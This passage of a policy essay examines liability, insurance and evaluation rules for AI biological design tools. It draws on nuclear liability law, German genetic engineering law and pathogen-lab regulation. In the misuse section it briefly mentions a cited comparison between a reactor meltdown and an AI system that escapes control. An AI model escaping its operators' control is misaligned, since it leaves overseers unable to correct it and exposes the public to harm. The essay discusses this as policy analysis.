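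After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defences, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Victims would depend on this scheme because ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

### The Paris and Vienna conventions

Many other countries follow the Paris Convention of 1960 or the Vienna Convention of 1963, which governments revised in 1997. WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), a fact sheet from a nuclear transport industry body, describes the rules the two conventions share. Only the operator is liable, and it must pay whether or not it was careless, although victims must still prove that the accident caused their losses. National law may cap what the operator owes, but not below the treaty's minimum. The operator must also hold insurance or other financial security.

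Lawyers call the rule that only the operator is liable "channelling". The *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's official explanation of the treaty, gives two reasons for it. Victims would otherwise struggle to work out which of several companies was legally responsible. If victims could sue a firm that supplied pumps, every supplier would also have to insure against the same accident, which would cost a great deal without giving victims any more money.

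American law gets a similar result in a different way. Victims can win a case against a supplier, but the operator has to cover what the supplier owes, as the trade publication NEI Magazine explains.

The minimum amounts vary widely. The original Vienna Convention requires only $5 million, at the dollar's 1963 value in gold. Countries in the Paris system now guarantee at least €1.5 billion, according to NEA's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021). The operator provides at least €700 million of this, the country where the plant stands contributes up to €500 million, and the countries in a supplementary agreement signed in Brussels jointly contribute up to €300 million.

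Before January 2022 the minimum liability for operators was only about €6 million, though many countries already required more. The UK government (2022) said that Britain's limit would rise over several years from £140 million to €1.2 billion, enough for the operator to take over the government's share. Germany, Japan and Switzerland do not cap the operator's liability.

Even with decades of experience, insurers will not cover everything these treaties require. The revised Paris Convention gives people 30 years instead of 10 to claim for injuries or deaths. In most of its member countries, insurers declined to cover the extra 20 years, so operators or governments had to find other forms of security. Biological harm might take less time to appear than a cancer caused by radiation, but a published model could stay in use for just as long.

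### What Three Mile Island and Fukushima cost

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Private insurers, who had $140 million available, advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Insurers spent about $71 million in total on claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

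Price-Anderson worked well in this case, but only its private insurance was needed. No American accident has cost enough to require payments from other reactor owners.

The 2011 disaster at Fukushima was a much harder test. An earthquake and tsunami led to radioactive releases from three reactors owned by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which had unlimited strict liability under Japanese law. By April 2025 the company had paid about 11.55 trillion yen, including some decontamination costs, according to TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025).

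Very little of that money came from cover that existed before the accident. TEPCO (2026) reported that it had received 188.9 billion yen under an indemnity contract required by law, and 11,546.6 billion yen in grants from a state-backed corporation set up after the disaster. The contract supplied 1.6% of the total. Japan's nuclear operators are supposed to repay the grants gradually through annual contributions.

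Strict liability did make it easier to win a case. In September 2026 a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to 103 people affected by the evacuations. It held the company responsible regardless of negligence but did not hold the government liable, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). TEPCO owed the money under the law, but the government made sure the company could pay. A country that made a small biotechnology company strictly liable for an epidemic would probably also have to make sure there was money to pay the claims.

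### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics of Price-Anderson say it subsidises nuclear power, because owners do not pay for insurance against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a guaranteed source of money, perhaps sooner than through ordinary lawsuits, and that the scheme has cost taxpayers little. The Congressional Research Service compares the liability cap with the damage from Fukushima, which media reports put above $90 billion. For a similar American accident involving three reactors, the cap would be $47.8 billion.

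Both sides have a point, and the size of the subsidy depends on how likely a very costly accident is. Suppose a single reactor had a 1 in 1 million chance each year of an accident costing $90 billion. The cap would leave about $73.7 billion uncovered, so the subsidy would be worth about $73,700 a year, which is small compared with a $1.1 million premium. At 1 in 100,000, it would be worth about $737,000 a year.

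For a design tool, the same kind of cap could subsidize the developer by leaving the public with almost all of the expected cost. In the invented example used earlier for liability insurance, releasing a tool had an expected cost of $10 million, but only $10,000 of that fell within $1 billion of cover. A $1 billion cap would leave the public with the other 99.9%. However, an uninsured developer with $10 million in assets already receives a larger subsidy than this.

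### Trout's proposal for AI developers

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Cristian Trout (2024), an independent researcher, proposes applying the nuclear model to companies that build frontier AI. A special liability rule would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers could define them by the cost of the damage, the type of technical failure or the kind of threat, such as a biological weapon. The developer would be strictly liable, nobody else would be, and the law would cap the amount.

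Trout argues that a liability cap need not encourage carelessness. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose, he says, so a cap well above its assets, combined with compulsory insurance, makes the company pay more than it otherwise would. He doubts that a cap far above, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful. He thinks it would only make them scale back their work, and would raise premiums beyond what they could afford.

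He also argues that the companies most likely to lead a risky industry are those that underestimate its dangers. If insurers charge for the risk in advance, an overconfident company has to pay for it whatever its executives believe. This argument applies well to design tools, because if ten laboratories could each publish a dangerous model and nine hold back, the one that rates the risk lowest can still release its model to everyone.

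Trout's most ambitious claim is that insurers would act as private regulators. Insurers often do little to make their customers safer, because research and inspections cost money and rival insurers can copy the results. He expects AI to be different because the possible losses are so large that insurers would have to pool their money, as American nuclear insurers do, and because developers could not avoid inspections by going without insurance. The pool would then have reasons to study the risks, inspect developers, advise them and lobby for stricter rules.

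He offers evidence from nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells liability cover for reactors, sends engineers to inspect plants and shares its recommendations. A separate insurer owned by the utilities requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects plants. When managers at one utility ignored warnings, the institute took those warnings to the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

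This is good evidence that private inspectors can influence powerful companies. It is weaker evidence about insurers, because the most striking example involves an industry body. The NRC also regulated the same plants throughout, so it is hard to say how much of their safety was due to private inspection. Trout does not claim that insurance can replace regulation.

Several parts of the plan would have to change for biological design tools. A $200 billion cap is irrelevant to a university laboratory, and an insurer could not afford to inspect a laboratory closely for a small premium. If the 13 tools that the Global Risk Index rated as high concern each paid $10,000, the insurer would receive $130,000, which might pay for one specialist. By comparison, an average nuclear site pays about $1.5 million a year. The government would therefore have to carry out or fund most of the evaluations, and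 insurers could use the results to set premiums.

Making the developer exclusively liable could also protect others who were at fault. If a DNA supplier filled a dangerous order without screening it, or a start-up fine-tuned a harmless protein model on virus data, exclusive liability would stop victims from suing either of them. A law for design tools should allow those claims.

### Many developers and uncertain causes

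Price-Anderson can rely on payments collected after an accident because reactor owners are easy to find. They hold licences, and few would abandon a working power station to avoid paying. Developers of design tools need no licence. By the time a model contributes to a disaster, the start-up that built it may have closed, or the doctoral student who wrote its code may have moved abroad. Any law that relied on later payments would need to cover few enough developers for a regulator to keep track of them, and might require them to pay a deposit before releasing a tool.

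Nuclear law also leaves out many small users of radioactive material. Research laboratories with only small amounts of fissionable material fall outside the Paris Convention. American reactors below 100 megawatts need no more than $74 million of cover, and the exact amount depends partly on how many people live nearby. Lawmakers could copy this by exempting low-risk design tools and requiring less cover for moderate-risk ones. This would be harder than in nuclear law, where an inspector can weigh the uranium, because specialists still disagree about how to measure a model's danger.

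Proving what caused the harm would be much harder for an outbreak than for a nuclear accident. Instruments can detect a radiation leak and trace it to a plant, even if nobody can be sure later which cancers it caused. An outbreak may look natural at first, and scientists still disagree about how Covid-19 began. Channelling helps when everyone knows which plant failed but not which contractor was to blame, but it would not help victims who cannot show that a design tool was involved.

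Signed design records and DNA suppliers' records would help mainly with accidents at honest companies, because a criminal running a downloaded model would be unlikely to attach a record to his design.

### Control and deliberate misuse

The NEA document justifies holding operators liable on the grounds that they are in the best position to keep their plants safe. A developer that runs a protein model as a monitored service is in much the same position, but one that has published the weights is not.

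The treaty's rules on transport suggest one way to divide responsibility. A company that sends nuclear material to another plant stays liable until the receiving operator takes charge of it or accepts liability in a written contract. Similarly, a developer could remain liable for its model until an insured company agreed to take over liability for an altered version. This would be difficult because, unlike a container of spent fuel, the same weights can be held by thousands of people at once, most of whom would never sign such an agreement.

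Nuclear liability covers deliberate acts as well as accidents. The NRC lists theft and sabotage among the causes that Price-Anderson covers, and under the Paris Convention the operator is still liable for material stolen from its plant. *Catastrophic Liability* cites nuclear operators' responsibility for what outsiders do as a precedent for making AI companies liable for misuse. However, its main comparison is between a reactor meltdown and an AI system that escapes control, both of which are failures of the operator's own technology.

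Nuclear law supports liability for stolen model weights, which Gopal and colleagues also proposed, more directly than liability for published ones. A thief has to get past the operator's guards to take nuclear fuel, whereas anyone who downloads a public model does so with the developer's permission. Supporters of liability for published weights can argue that choosing to publish is worse than failing to prevent a theft. That argument is reasonable when a model is dangerous, but publication, unlike theft, also benefits other scientists.

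The Paris Convention excludes liability for damage directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection. If lawmakers copied this exception, a developer could argue that it owed nothing after a covert attack by a foreign state. Sandbrink expected state programmes to be among the main beneficiaries of design tools, so the exception could remove one of the main cases the law was meant to cover.

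### Losses without a border

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) classifies risks by their complexity and how long a response takes. It treats a nuclear accident as a relatively simple risk with long-lasting effects. Private insurance works best for simple risks, because insurers can identify the victims and estimate the damage. A pandemic would be closer to Tran's examples of complex emergencies, such as a global financial crisis, in which governments have to respond quickly and may disagree about what to do.

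A contagious virus multiplies as it spreads, whereas radiation from a damaged reactor can cross borders but spreads out and decays. If 100 million people fell ill and shared a $1 billion fund equally, each would receive $10. The nuclear treaties usually give jurisdiction to the country where the accident happened. After an epidemic, it might be unclear where the outbreak started, and claimants in 100 countries might want to use their own courts.

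### How much a pool could pay

If 60 developers of high-risk tools each paid $1 million into a common fund, the fund would hold $60 million. The table compares this amount with three hypothetical losses.

| Loss | Share the fund could pay | What each developer would owe to cover it in full |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | All of it | About $0.8 million |
| $1 billion | 6% | About $16.7 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.006% | About $16.7 billion |

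Even if each developer could pay $158 million, like a reactor owner, the pool would reach only about $9.5 billion, less than 1% of a $1 trillion loss. But the National Academies thought that a toxin designed with existing tools would probably do local harm, and a pool of this size might compensate the victims of such an attack. The law could therefore use a pool for local disasters and make other arrangements for epidemics.

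Catastrophe bonds could be used to borrow from investors. Investors put up money and receive high interest, but if a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of what they put in, and that money goes to victims. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. The whole market is worth tens of billions of dollars, so it could add a lot to a $60 million fund but could not cover $1 trillion.

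It is harder to decide when a bond should pay. If it paid whenever an epidemic killed a certain number of people, victims would not need to prove that anyone had used a design tool. But natural epidemics would also trigger it, so developers would mostly be paying for risks they did not create. If it paid only when AI was involved, investors would have an incentive to dispute the evidence. The World Bank sold pandemic bonds with detailed payment conditions in 2017, and they did not pay out until April 2020, when Covid-19 had already spread around the world. The payment was about $196 million.

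State backing could provide far more money. Trout suggests that governments could reinsure or indemnify developers against risks that private insurers cannot bear, as some already do for terrorism and nuclear power. A government would probably pay for much of the damage from a biological catastrophe anyway. If it agreed to this in advance, it could charge developers a fee and refuse to cover any model that had not passed an independent evaluation.

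Most developers could not afford a full fee. For the invented release with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss, the government's cover above the first $1 billion would be worth $9.99 million. The government would have to charge much less or accept that few covered tools would be released. Tran questions whether public money should underwrite private technology that, unlike vaccines, does not clearly produce public benefits. Her objection is stronger for a company that sells access to a chatbot than for a university that gives away a protein model.

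Price-Anderson contains a useful precedent for universities and other non-profit developers. The US Department of Energy covers the full liability of the contractors that run its nuclear facilities, up to $16.6 billion for each accident. It can still fine them for breaking safety rules, although the law limits fines on non-profit contractors to their management fees under the contract. A science agency could offer similar protection to a laboratory that built a high-risk tool with public money, if the laboratory followed the agency's conditions on testing and release. The laboratory would have less to lose from a disaster, so the agency would have to rely mainly on those conditions to keep it careful.

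### A closer precedent in genetic engineering law

Germany's Genetic Engineering Act of 1990 deals with a risk much more like that of biological design tools. It makes an operator strictly liable if the engineered properties of an organism kill or injure someone or damage property. The operator is generally the person or organisation that carries out the genetic engineering or releases the organism. The Act caps liability at €85 million and provides for compulsory financial cover for releases and for laboratory work above the lowest of four safety levels.

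The Act also gives victims more help with evidence than nuclear law does. Once they show that a modified organism caused the damage, the court presumes that the organism's engineered properties were responsible. The operator can rebut this presumption by showing that the organism's other properties probably caused the damage. Victims can also demand information about the work if there are good grounds to think that it harmed them. A law on design tools could give people a similar right to see a developer's test results and records of use.

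The Act goes further in disputes between farmers. If pollen from modified crops contaminates a neighbour's harvest and nobody can tell which of several farms it came from, each farm can be liable. Germany's constitutional court upheld the Act's rules on such claims in 2010. The same approach could help a victim who knows that an attacker used one of three protein models. But it would be harsh on the two developers whose models were not used, so a legislature might prefer to have each developer pay only a share of the damages.

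German law puts liability on whoever works with the organism, not on the developer of the software. If a company in Munich used Evo 2 to design a bacterium that escaped and made people ill, the company would have to pay, while Evo 2's developer, the Arc Institute, would not be an operator under the Act. This is sensible for accidents, because the company decided to make the bacterium and controlled the laboratory. The rule also avoids the need to prove how much the software contributed.

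Deliberate attacks are different, because the person who made the organism is unlikely to have much money or insurance. Lawmakers could follow the German approach for accidents and add a narrower rule for misuse, under which developers are strictly liable only if they publish a model that an evaluation has found to be dangerous. The German cap would be far too low for an epidemic, so the misuse rule would need state backing. It would also depend on a separate duty to evaluate models.

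## What binding rules would cost research

Many biological design tools come from small academic groups that cannot easily pay for safety tests, insurance, secure hosting or lawyers. Opponents of binding rules therefore argue that a law meant for a few dangerous tools could stop harmless ones. Experience with earlier rules partly supports this argument. Research on dangerous pathogens became more expensive after the United States tightened its controls, although the field kept growing. The damage was greater in medical implants, where a rise in liability risk for manufacturers' suppliers sharply reduced innovation.

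### The price of compliance

Moulange and colleagues based their $10,000 estimate for training RoseTTAFold on Google Cloud's September 2023 rental price of $1,267 a month for a suitable graphics processor. At that price, running one processor all year so that outsiders could use a model online would cost about $15,200, roughly 50% more than the training estimate.

A rarely used tool could share a machine and cost less to host, while a popular one would need several processors and someone to maintain the service. Rivera thinks hosting would be too expensive for most academic groups, and Carter and Wheeler say the cost can be prohibitive for heavily used tools, but neither report gives an estimate.

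Evaluation has no standard price because there is no standard test. If it took three months of work by a specialist whose salary and overheads come to $120,000 a year, it would cost $30,000. The table adds this invented figure to the hosting estimate and the invented $10,000 premium from the earlier insurance example.

| Item | Cost | Compared with training RoseTTAFold |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluation | $30,000 | 3 times |
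| A year's hosting on one processor | $15,200 | 1.5 times |
| Insurance premium | $10,000 | Equal |
| Total | $55,200 | 5.5 times |

The $55,200 would be a small expense for a company training a large language model. It would have added less than 0.1% to the cost of training GPT-4, which was reportedly about $63 million.

But training is only a small part of what a design tool costs. If three researchers each cost $100,000 a year and spent two years on a tool, their time would cost $600,000. The extra $55,200 would add about 9% to that, far less than a fivefold increase, though it would still hurt a laboratory on a fixed grant.

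The timing of the costs could cause more trouble than their size. A laboratory pays for an evaluation once, and could include the cost in a grant application. Hosting costs continue for as long as people use the tool, and insurance costs might too. Carter and Wheeler report that academic laboratories receive little or no money to maintain finished projects. Publishing the weights keeps a tool available after the grant has run out and the staff have left. If the law required hosting instead, or annual insurance, the university would have to keep paying or shut the tool down.

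### Delay before publication

Compulsory evaluation delays every tool it covers, including those that pass. Under the American AI Security Act, the delay could last up to 60 days. In that time, an academic team could lose credit for a discovery to a rival, especially one in a country without the rule.

The evaluation could often overlap with other work. *Science* published the paper on AI-designed phages almost 11 months after the researchers first posted it, so a two-month review would have fitted in that time. One of Carter and Wheeler's interviewees said biologists may want to keep a tool closed while they finish their own laboratory experiments. Teams that normally post a paper and the model's weights on the same day would lose the most time.

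Binding rules could also hurt patients by slowing drug development. According to the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, the number of new drugs approved per $1 billion of inflation-adjusted research spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2012. Design tools might help reverse that decline. But a drug usually takes more than ten years to develop, and a two-month wait for one new tool would rarely delay a drug by two months, because researchers could keep using the tools they already had.

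Strict liability imposes no waiting period. But if the law also required insurance, a developer could not release its tool until it found an insurer, and no regulatory deadline would limit how long that took.

### What science loses when weights stay private

In 2024 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3 without requiring Google DeepMind to release the code. Scientists could use the model only on a website, which limited them to a fixed list of small molecules and ten submissions a day. Rivera describes an open letter in which researchers complained that even the paper's peer reviewers had no access to the code, so nobody could properly check the company's claims. They also feared that other groups would waste time rebuilding the model, as researchers had done with AlphaFold 2. Google DeepMind later promised to release the code and weights.

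Private weights also make it harder to adapt a tool. A laboratory that wants to fine-tune a protein model on its own enzymes normally needs a copy of the weights. Some hosting services partly solve this. Carter and Wheeler point to Together.ai, a commercial platform where users can fine-tune Evo and keep their own data private. They say that many users need only a model's output and that few developers need the deepest access. Those developers are also the most likely to build the next tool, so the whole field could slow if they lost that access.

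An evaluation duty would cause this loss only when officials restricted a model after testing it. Liability for published weights would affect more developers, because a cautious university might keep even a very low-risk model private. The university would be liable for a disaster, while others would get most of the benefits of publication.

### Liability and open-source licences

The best evidence on this kind of caution comes from medical implants. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) studied a sudden rise in liability risk for American companies that supplied polymers to implant makers. They used difference-in-differences to compare the change in innovation among affected products with the change among similar unaffected products. Innovation in implants fell substantially, but the suppliers' patenting of polymers did not change significantly.

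A polymer supplier could stop selling to implant makers and keep its other customers. The developer of a general protein model is in a similar position, since other teams build specialised tools from its work. If the developers of ESM-2 had decided not to publish it because of liability, the 58 models in Epoch AI's database that are based on it might not exist, or might have been based on a worse model. A laboratory that gives its model away also has less reason than a polymer company to accept the risk, because it earns nothing from users.

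Lawsuits can also improve safety. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a separate study of medical devices by Galasso and Luo, found that litigation reduced new products in the category concerned but did not affect other categories or slow the companies' patenting. Litigation also seemed to lead companies to develop safer devices. The threat of liability might likewise push developers of design tools towards safer releases, although most academic developers lack the sales revenue that medical device companies can use to pay for improvements.

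Open-source developers now rely on disclaimers to limit their risk. Moulange and colleagues cite two widely used licences, GPLv3 and Apache 2.0, which both provide software without a warranty and exclude most liability for damage. Developers want these clauses because they cannot choose who uses their software and, since they charge nothing for it, have no income from it to pay a claim. Both licences make exceptions where the law requires, so a legislature could override the disclaimers without anyone rewriting them.

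A licence probably cannot bind someone who never agreed to it, so overriding it would mainly expose developers to claims from their own users, such as a drug company seeking to recover damages it had paid. Volunteers who had corrected a few lines of code might also worry about being sued.

A legislature could avoid most of this by leaving disclaimers in force between developers and users, but never against claims by members of the public after a catastrophe. It could also make the university or company liable instead of individual contributors, so a doctoral student would not risk bankruptcy by publishing her thesis work. The university would still have to consider the cost of a disaster, which is the purpose of the liability rule.

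### The experience of pathogen laboratories

American rules on "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, are the closest precedent with measured effects. Since 1997, laboratories have had to register before sending or receiving these agents. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress extended registration to anyone who possessed them and required government background checks on staff. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) reviewed the evidence on how these rules affected research. Morse had co-chaired the committee that designed the original framework, so he was not a neutral observer.

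The most useful study in his review is by Dias and colleagues, who counted research papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus per $1 million of funding. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules didn't cover, to see how research costs were changing apart from the rules.

| Subject | Covered by the rules? | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
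|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Relative to *Klebsiella* papers, anthrax papers became about 3.7 times as expensive and Ebola papers about 1.5 times. The rules probably caused only part of this increase. Morse points out that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research, or for the rising cost of laboratory animals and high-containment experiments. Funding also surged after 2001, and a new laboratory may spend money for years before it publishes much.

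The total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose markedly, and more institutions took part. New scientists entered the field, but many soon left. International collaboration declined on anthrax but not on Ebola. Several prominent scientists said publicly that they would give up research on select agents rather than meet the legal requirements.

In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers working with these agents said they had spent research money on the required security improvements, and more than 20% said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. Yet in a later survey, 93.4% of respondents agreed that the government should regulate the agents. Scientists who had left the field because of the rules probably did not take part, so actual support may have been lower.

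A rule on design tools should cost less than these controls, because a developer would not have to install alarms or build barriers around a freezer. But the pathogen rules came with a large increase in research funding, which may have hidden the harm they did to research. If Congress imposed new duties on protein designers without new funding, the number of papers might well fall.

The security benefit is harder to measure than the burden on research. Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents between 2004 and 2010, and investigators confirmed only one loss in 3,412 shipments. No comparable figures exist from before the rules, so nobody can tell how many thefts the rules prevented.

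### Where developers work

A strict national rule could also push research abroad. Bloomfield and colleagues found that 83% of the 59 publications on biological models in their sample had an author in the United States, Britain, China or Germany, and some had authors in more than one of these countries.

| Country | Share of publications with an author there |
|---|---|
| United States | 58% |
| United Kingdom | 19% |
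| China | 14% |
| Germany | 14% |

About 25 of the 59 publications have no American author, so a law passed by the United States alone would not cover them. A joint rule in all four countries would still leave out about ten. These numbers come from a 2024 paper and may understate China's share today, since the United States and China account for most models in Epoch AI's larger and more recent survey.

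American law would have a better chance of covering the largest models. Of the 20 trained with the most compute, only two lacked an American author, and one of them was an altered version of a language model from Meta, an American company. But a small model trained on sensitive virus data needs little equipment, so a team could build it almost anywhere. Supporters of evaluation are especially worried about such models, which gives them good reason to seek agreement with other countries early.

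International teams could release a model from another country without relocating any of their research. If a Boston group and a Zurich group built a model together, the Swiss researchers could publish the weights from their own university. The American law would have to specify whether the Boston group was responsible for that release. Holding the group responsible might lead foreign scientists to avoid American partners, but exempting it would make the law easy to evade.

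Stem cell research offers some evidence of how scientists respond to restrictions. In 2001 the American government limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared citations and publications across fields and found that American work after 2003 came mainly from elite institutions and researchers with international partners. Well-connected scientists could find other money or work with colleagues abroad, while others had fewer options. The policy restricted only federal funding, so a rule that also covered private research would leave scientists fewer ways to continue at home and more reason to work abroad.

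The stem cell study suggests that rules can concentrate research in rich institutions, but select agent research spread to more institutions after Congress tightened the law. Funding is a likely reason for the difference, since select agent research received far more money after 2001, whereas the stem cell policy barred federal support for work on newer cell lines. Evaluation and liability could both concentrate the development of design tools in large companies, which already employ lawyers and security staff. Liability would probably have the stronger effect, because university departments, unlike rich companies, cannot insure themselves.

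### Covering fewer tools and paying for the tests

Narrow coverage is the simplest way to protect harmless research. The select agent rules lacked it in 2005, when the government applied the same controls to every listed agent, although some were far less dangerous than others. In 2009 the government's scientific advisers recommended shortening the list or dividing it by risk. A presidential order the next year led officials to place 13 agents in a top tier with stricter security. A law on design tools could have risk tiers from the start.

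The criterion a law uses affects which developers pay to comply. Rivera reports that AlphaFold 3 took 1.38 × 10^23 operations to train, which puts it above President Biden's old threshold for biological models, while RFdiffusion took only 2.14 × 10^20. A compute threshold would therefore exempt the university laboratory behind RFdiffusion and cover Google, which can afford to comply. But RFdiffusion designs new proteins and AlphaFold 3 mainly predicts shapes, so Rivera thinks RFdiffusion could be the more hazardous. Criteria based on training data and function would cover dangerous tools more accurately, but some small groups would then have to comply. Small groups would also need a quick way to find out whether the law applied to them, or even exempt ones would spend money on lawyers.

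Bloomfield and colleagues want the government to fund its reviews well enough to make them fast. At the invented price of $30,000 per tool, testing 50 tools a year would cost $1.5 million. If each tool needed laboratory work that raised the price to $300,000, the total would be $15 million. Either sum is small for a national government, and public funding would spare small laboratories their largest one-off cost. It would also stop developers from shopping for a lenient tester.

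A later government could cut the budget for testing but keep the requirement, leaving laboratories to wait for tests that nobody has the staff to run. Congress could protect laboratories by setting a deadline for each review.

### Time limits

Without a deadline, a pause on research can last for years. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain projects intended to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. According to the Congressional Research Service, the pause would last until the executive branch adopted a new policy. It did so in December 2017, by which time a doctoral student could have spent most of her training waiting for permission to continue.

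A deadline helps only if the law says what happens when the agency misses it. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer could go ahead. This protects scientists, but it could also let a dangerous tool through because officials were too busy to examine it. If eight tools arrived each month and the agency could examine only five, three would be released untested.

The opposite rule, under which a late review blocks the release, would put the burden of the agency's delays on developers. A reasonable compromise would let most tools go ahead after 30 days and allow one extension if officials gave written reasons for concern. The agency would need to sort tools quickly on arrival to focus on the most worrying ones.

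### Shared hosting

If an evaluation led to managed access, a public platform could relieve the laboratory of most of the work. Rivera suggests that the Department of Energy's national laboratories host high-risk models, because they already have powerful computers and experience with classified research. He doubts that today's tools need such restrictions but expects riskier ones in the near to medium term.

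The platform could also control who gets access. Rivera recommends copying the "passport" system of All of Us, an American research programme that holds people's health and genetic data. A scientist's institution signs an agreement, and the scientist completes training and accepts a code of conduct. She can then use the data for many projects without repeating these steps, but must describe each new project. A biologist with a similar passport could use several protein models without applying separately to each laboratory.

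Hosting the most dangerous models on a single shared platform would attract thieves and foreign spies, and a failure could interrupt work at many laboratories at once. An American government host might also turn away scientists from certain countries, including some working on vaccines. Several platforms with common rules would reduce these problems but cost more.

### Exemptions and safe harbours

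Exempting small developers would remove almost all of the burden, but it would exempt dangerous tools along with harmless ones. A company could also avoid the rules by having a small academic partner publish its model. Reducing small developers' fees would be safer than removing their duties.

Congress has used a more limited exemption for medical implants. The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 protects most suppliers of raw materials from lawsuits over finished implants, while the implant makers remain liable. A law on design tools could similarly protect the developer of a general protein model and hold liable whoever fine-tuned it on dangerous data, which would keep useful general models available. But the person who fine-tuned the model might be a criminal or have no money, in which case victims would get nothing unless the government paid.

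A safe harbour for developers whose tools pass an evaluation would reduce insurance costs and encourage developers to cooperate with testers. Medical devices again provide a precedent. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval through the strictest review protects a device's maker from many claims under state law. Galasso and Luo found that giving federal law precedence over state law substantially affected the likelihood of litigation. They also found that litigation seemed to make devices safer, so protecting makers from it may reduce safety.

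A safe harbour could do more harm for design tools because the tests are less reliable. If a test missed one dangerous tool in ten, a full safe harbour would protect the developer of that tool even after a disaster. It would also give developers little reason to act on a danger they discovered after the test. To limit both problems, a legislature could cap a developer's liability after a pass and use public money to cover losses above the cap. It could also withdraw the protection from anyone who hid information or ignored a later warning.
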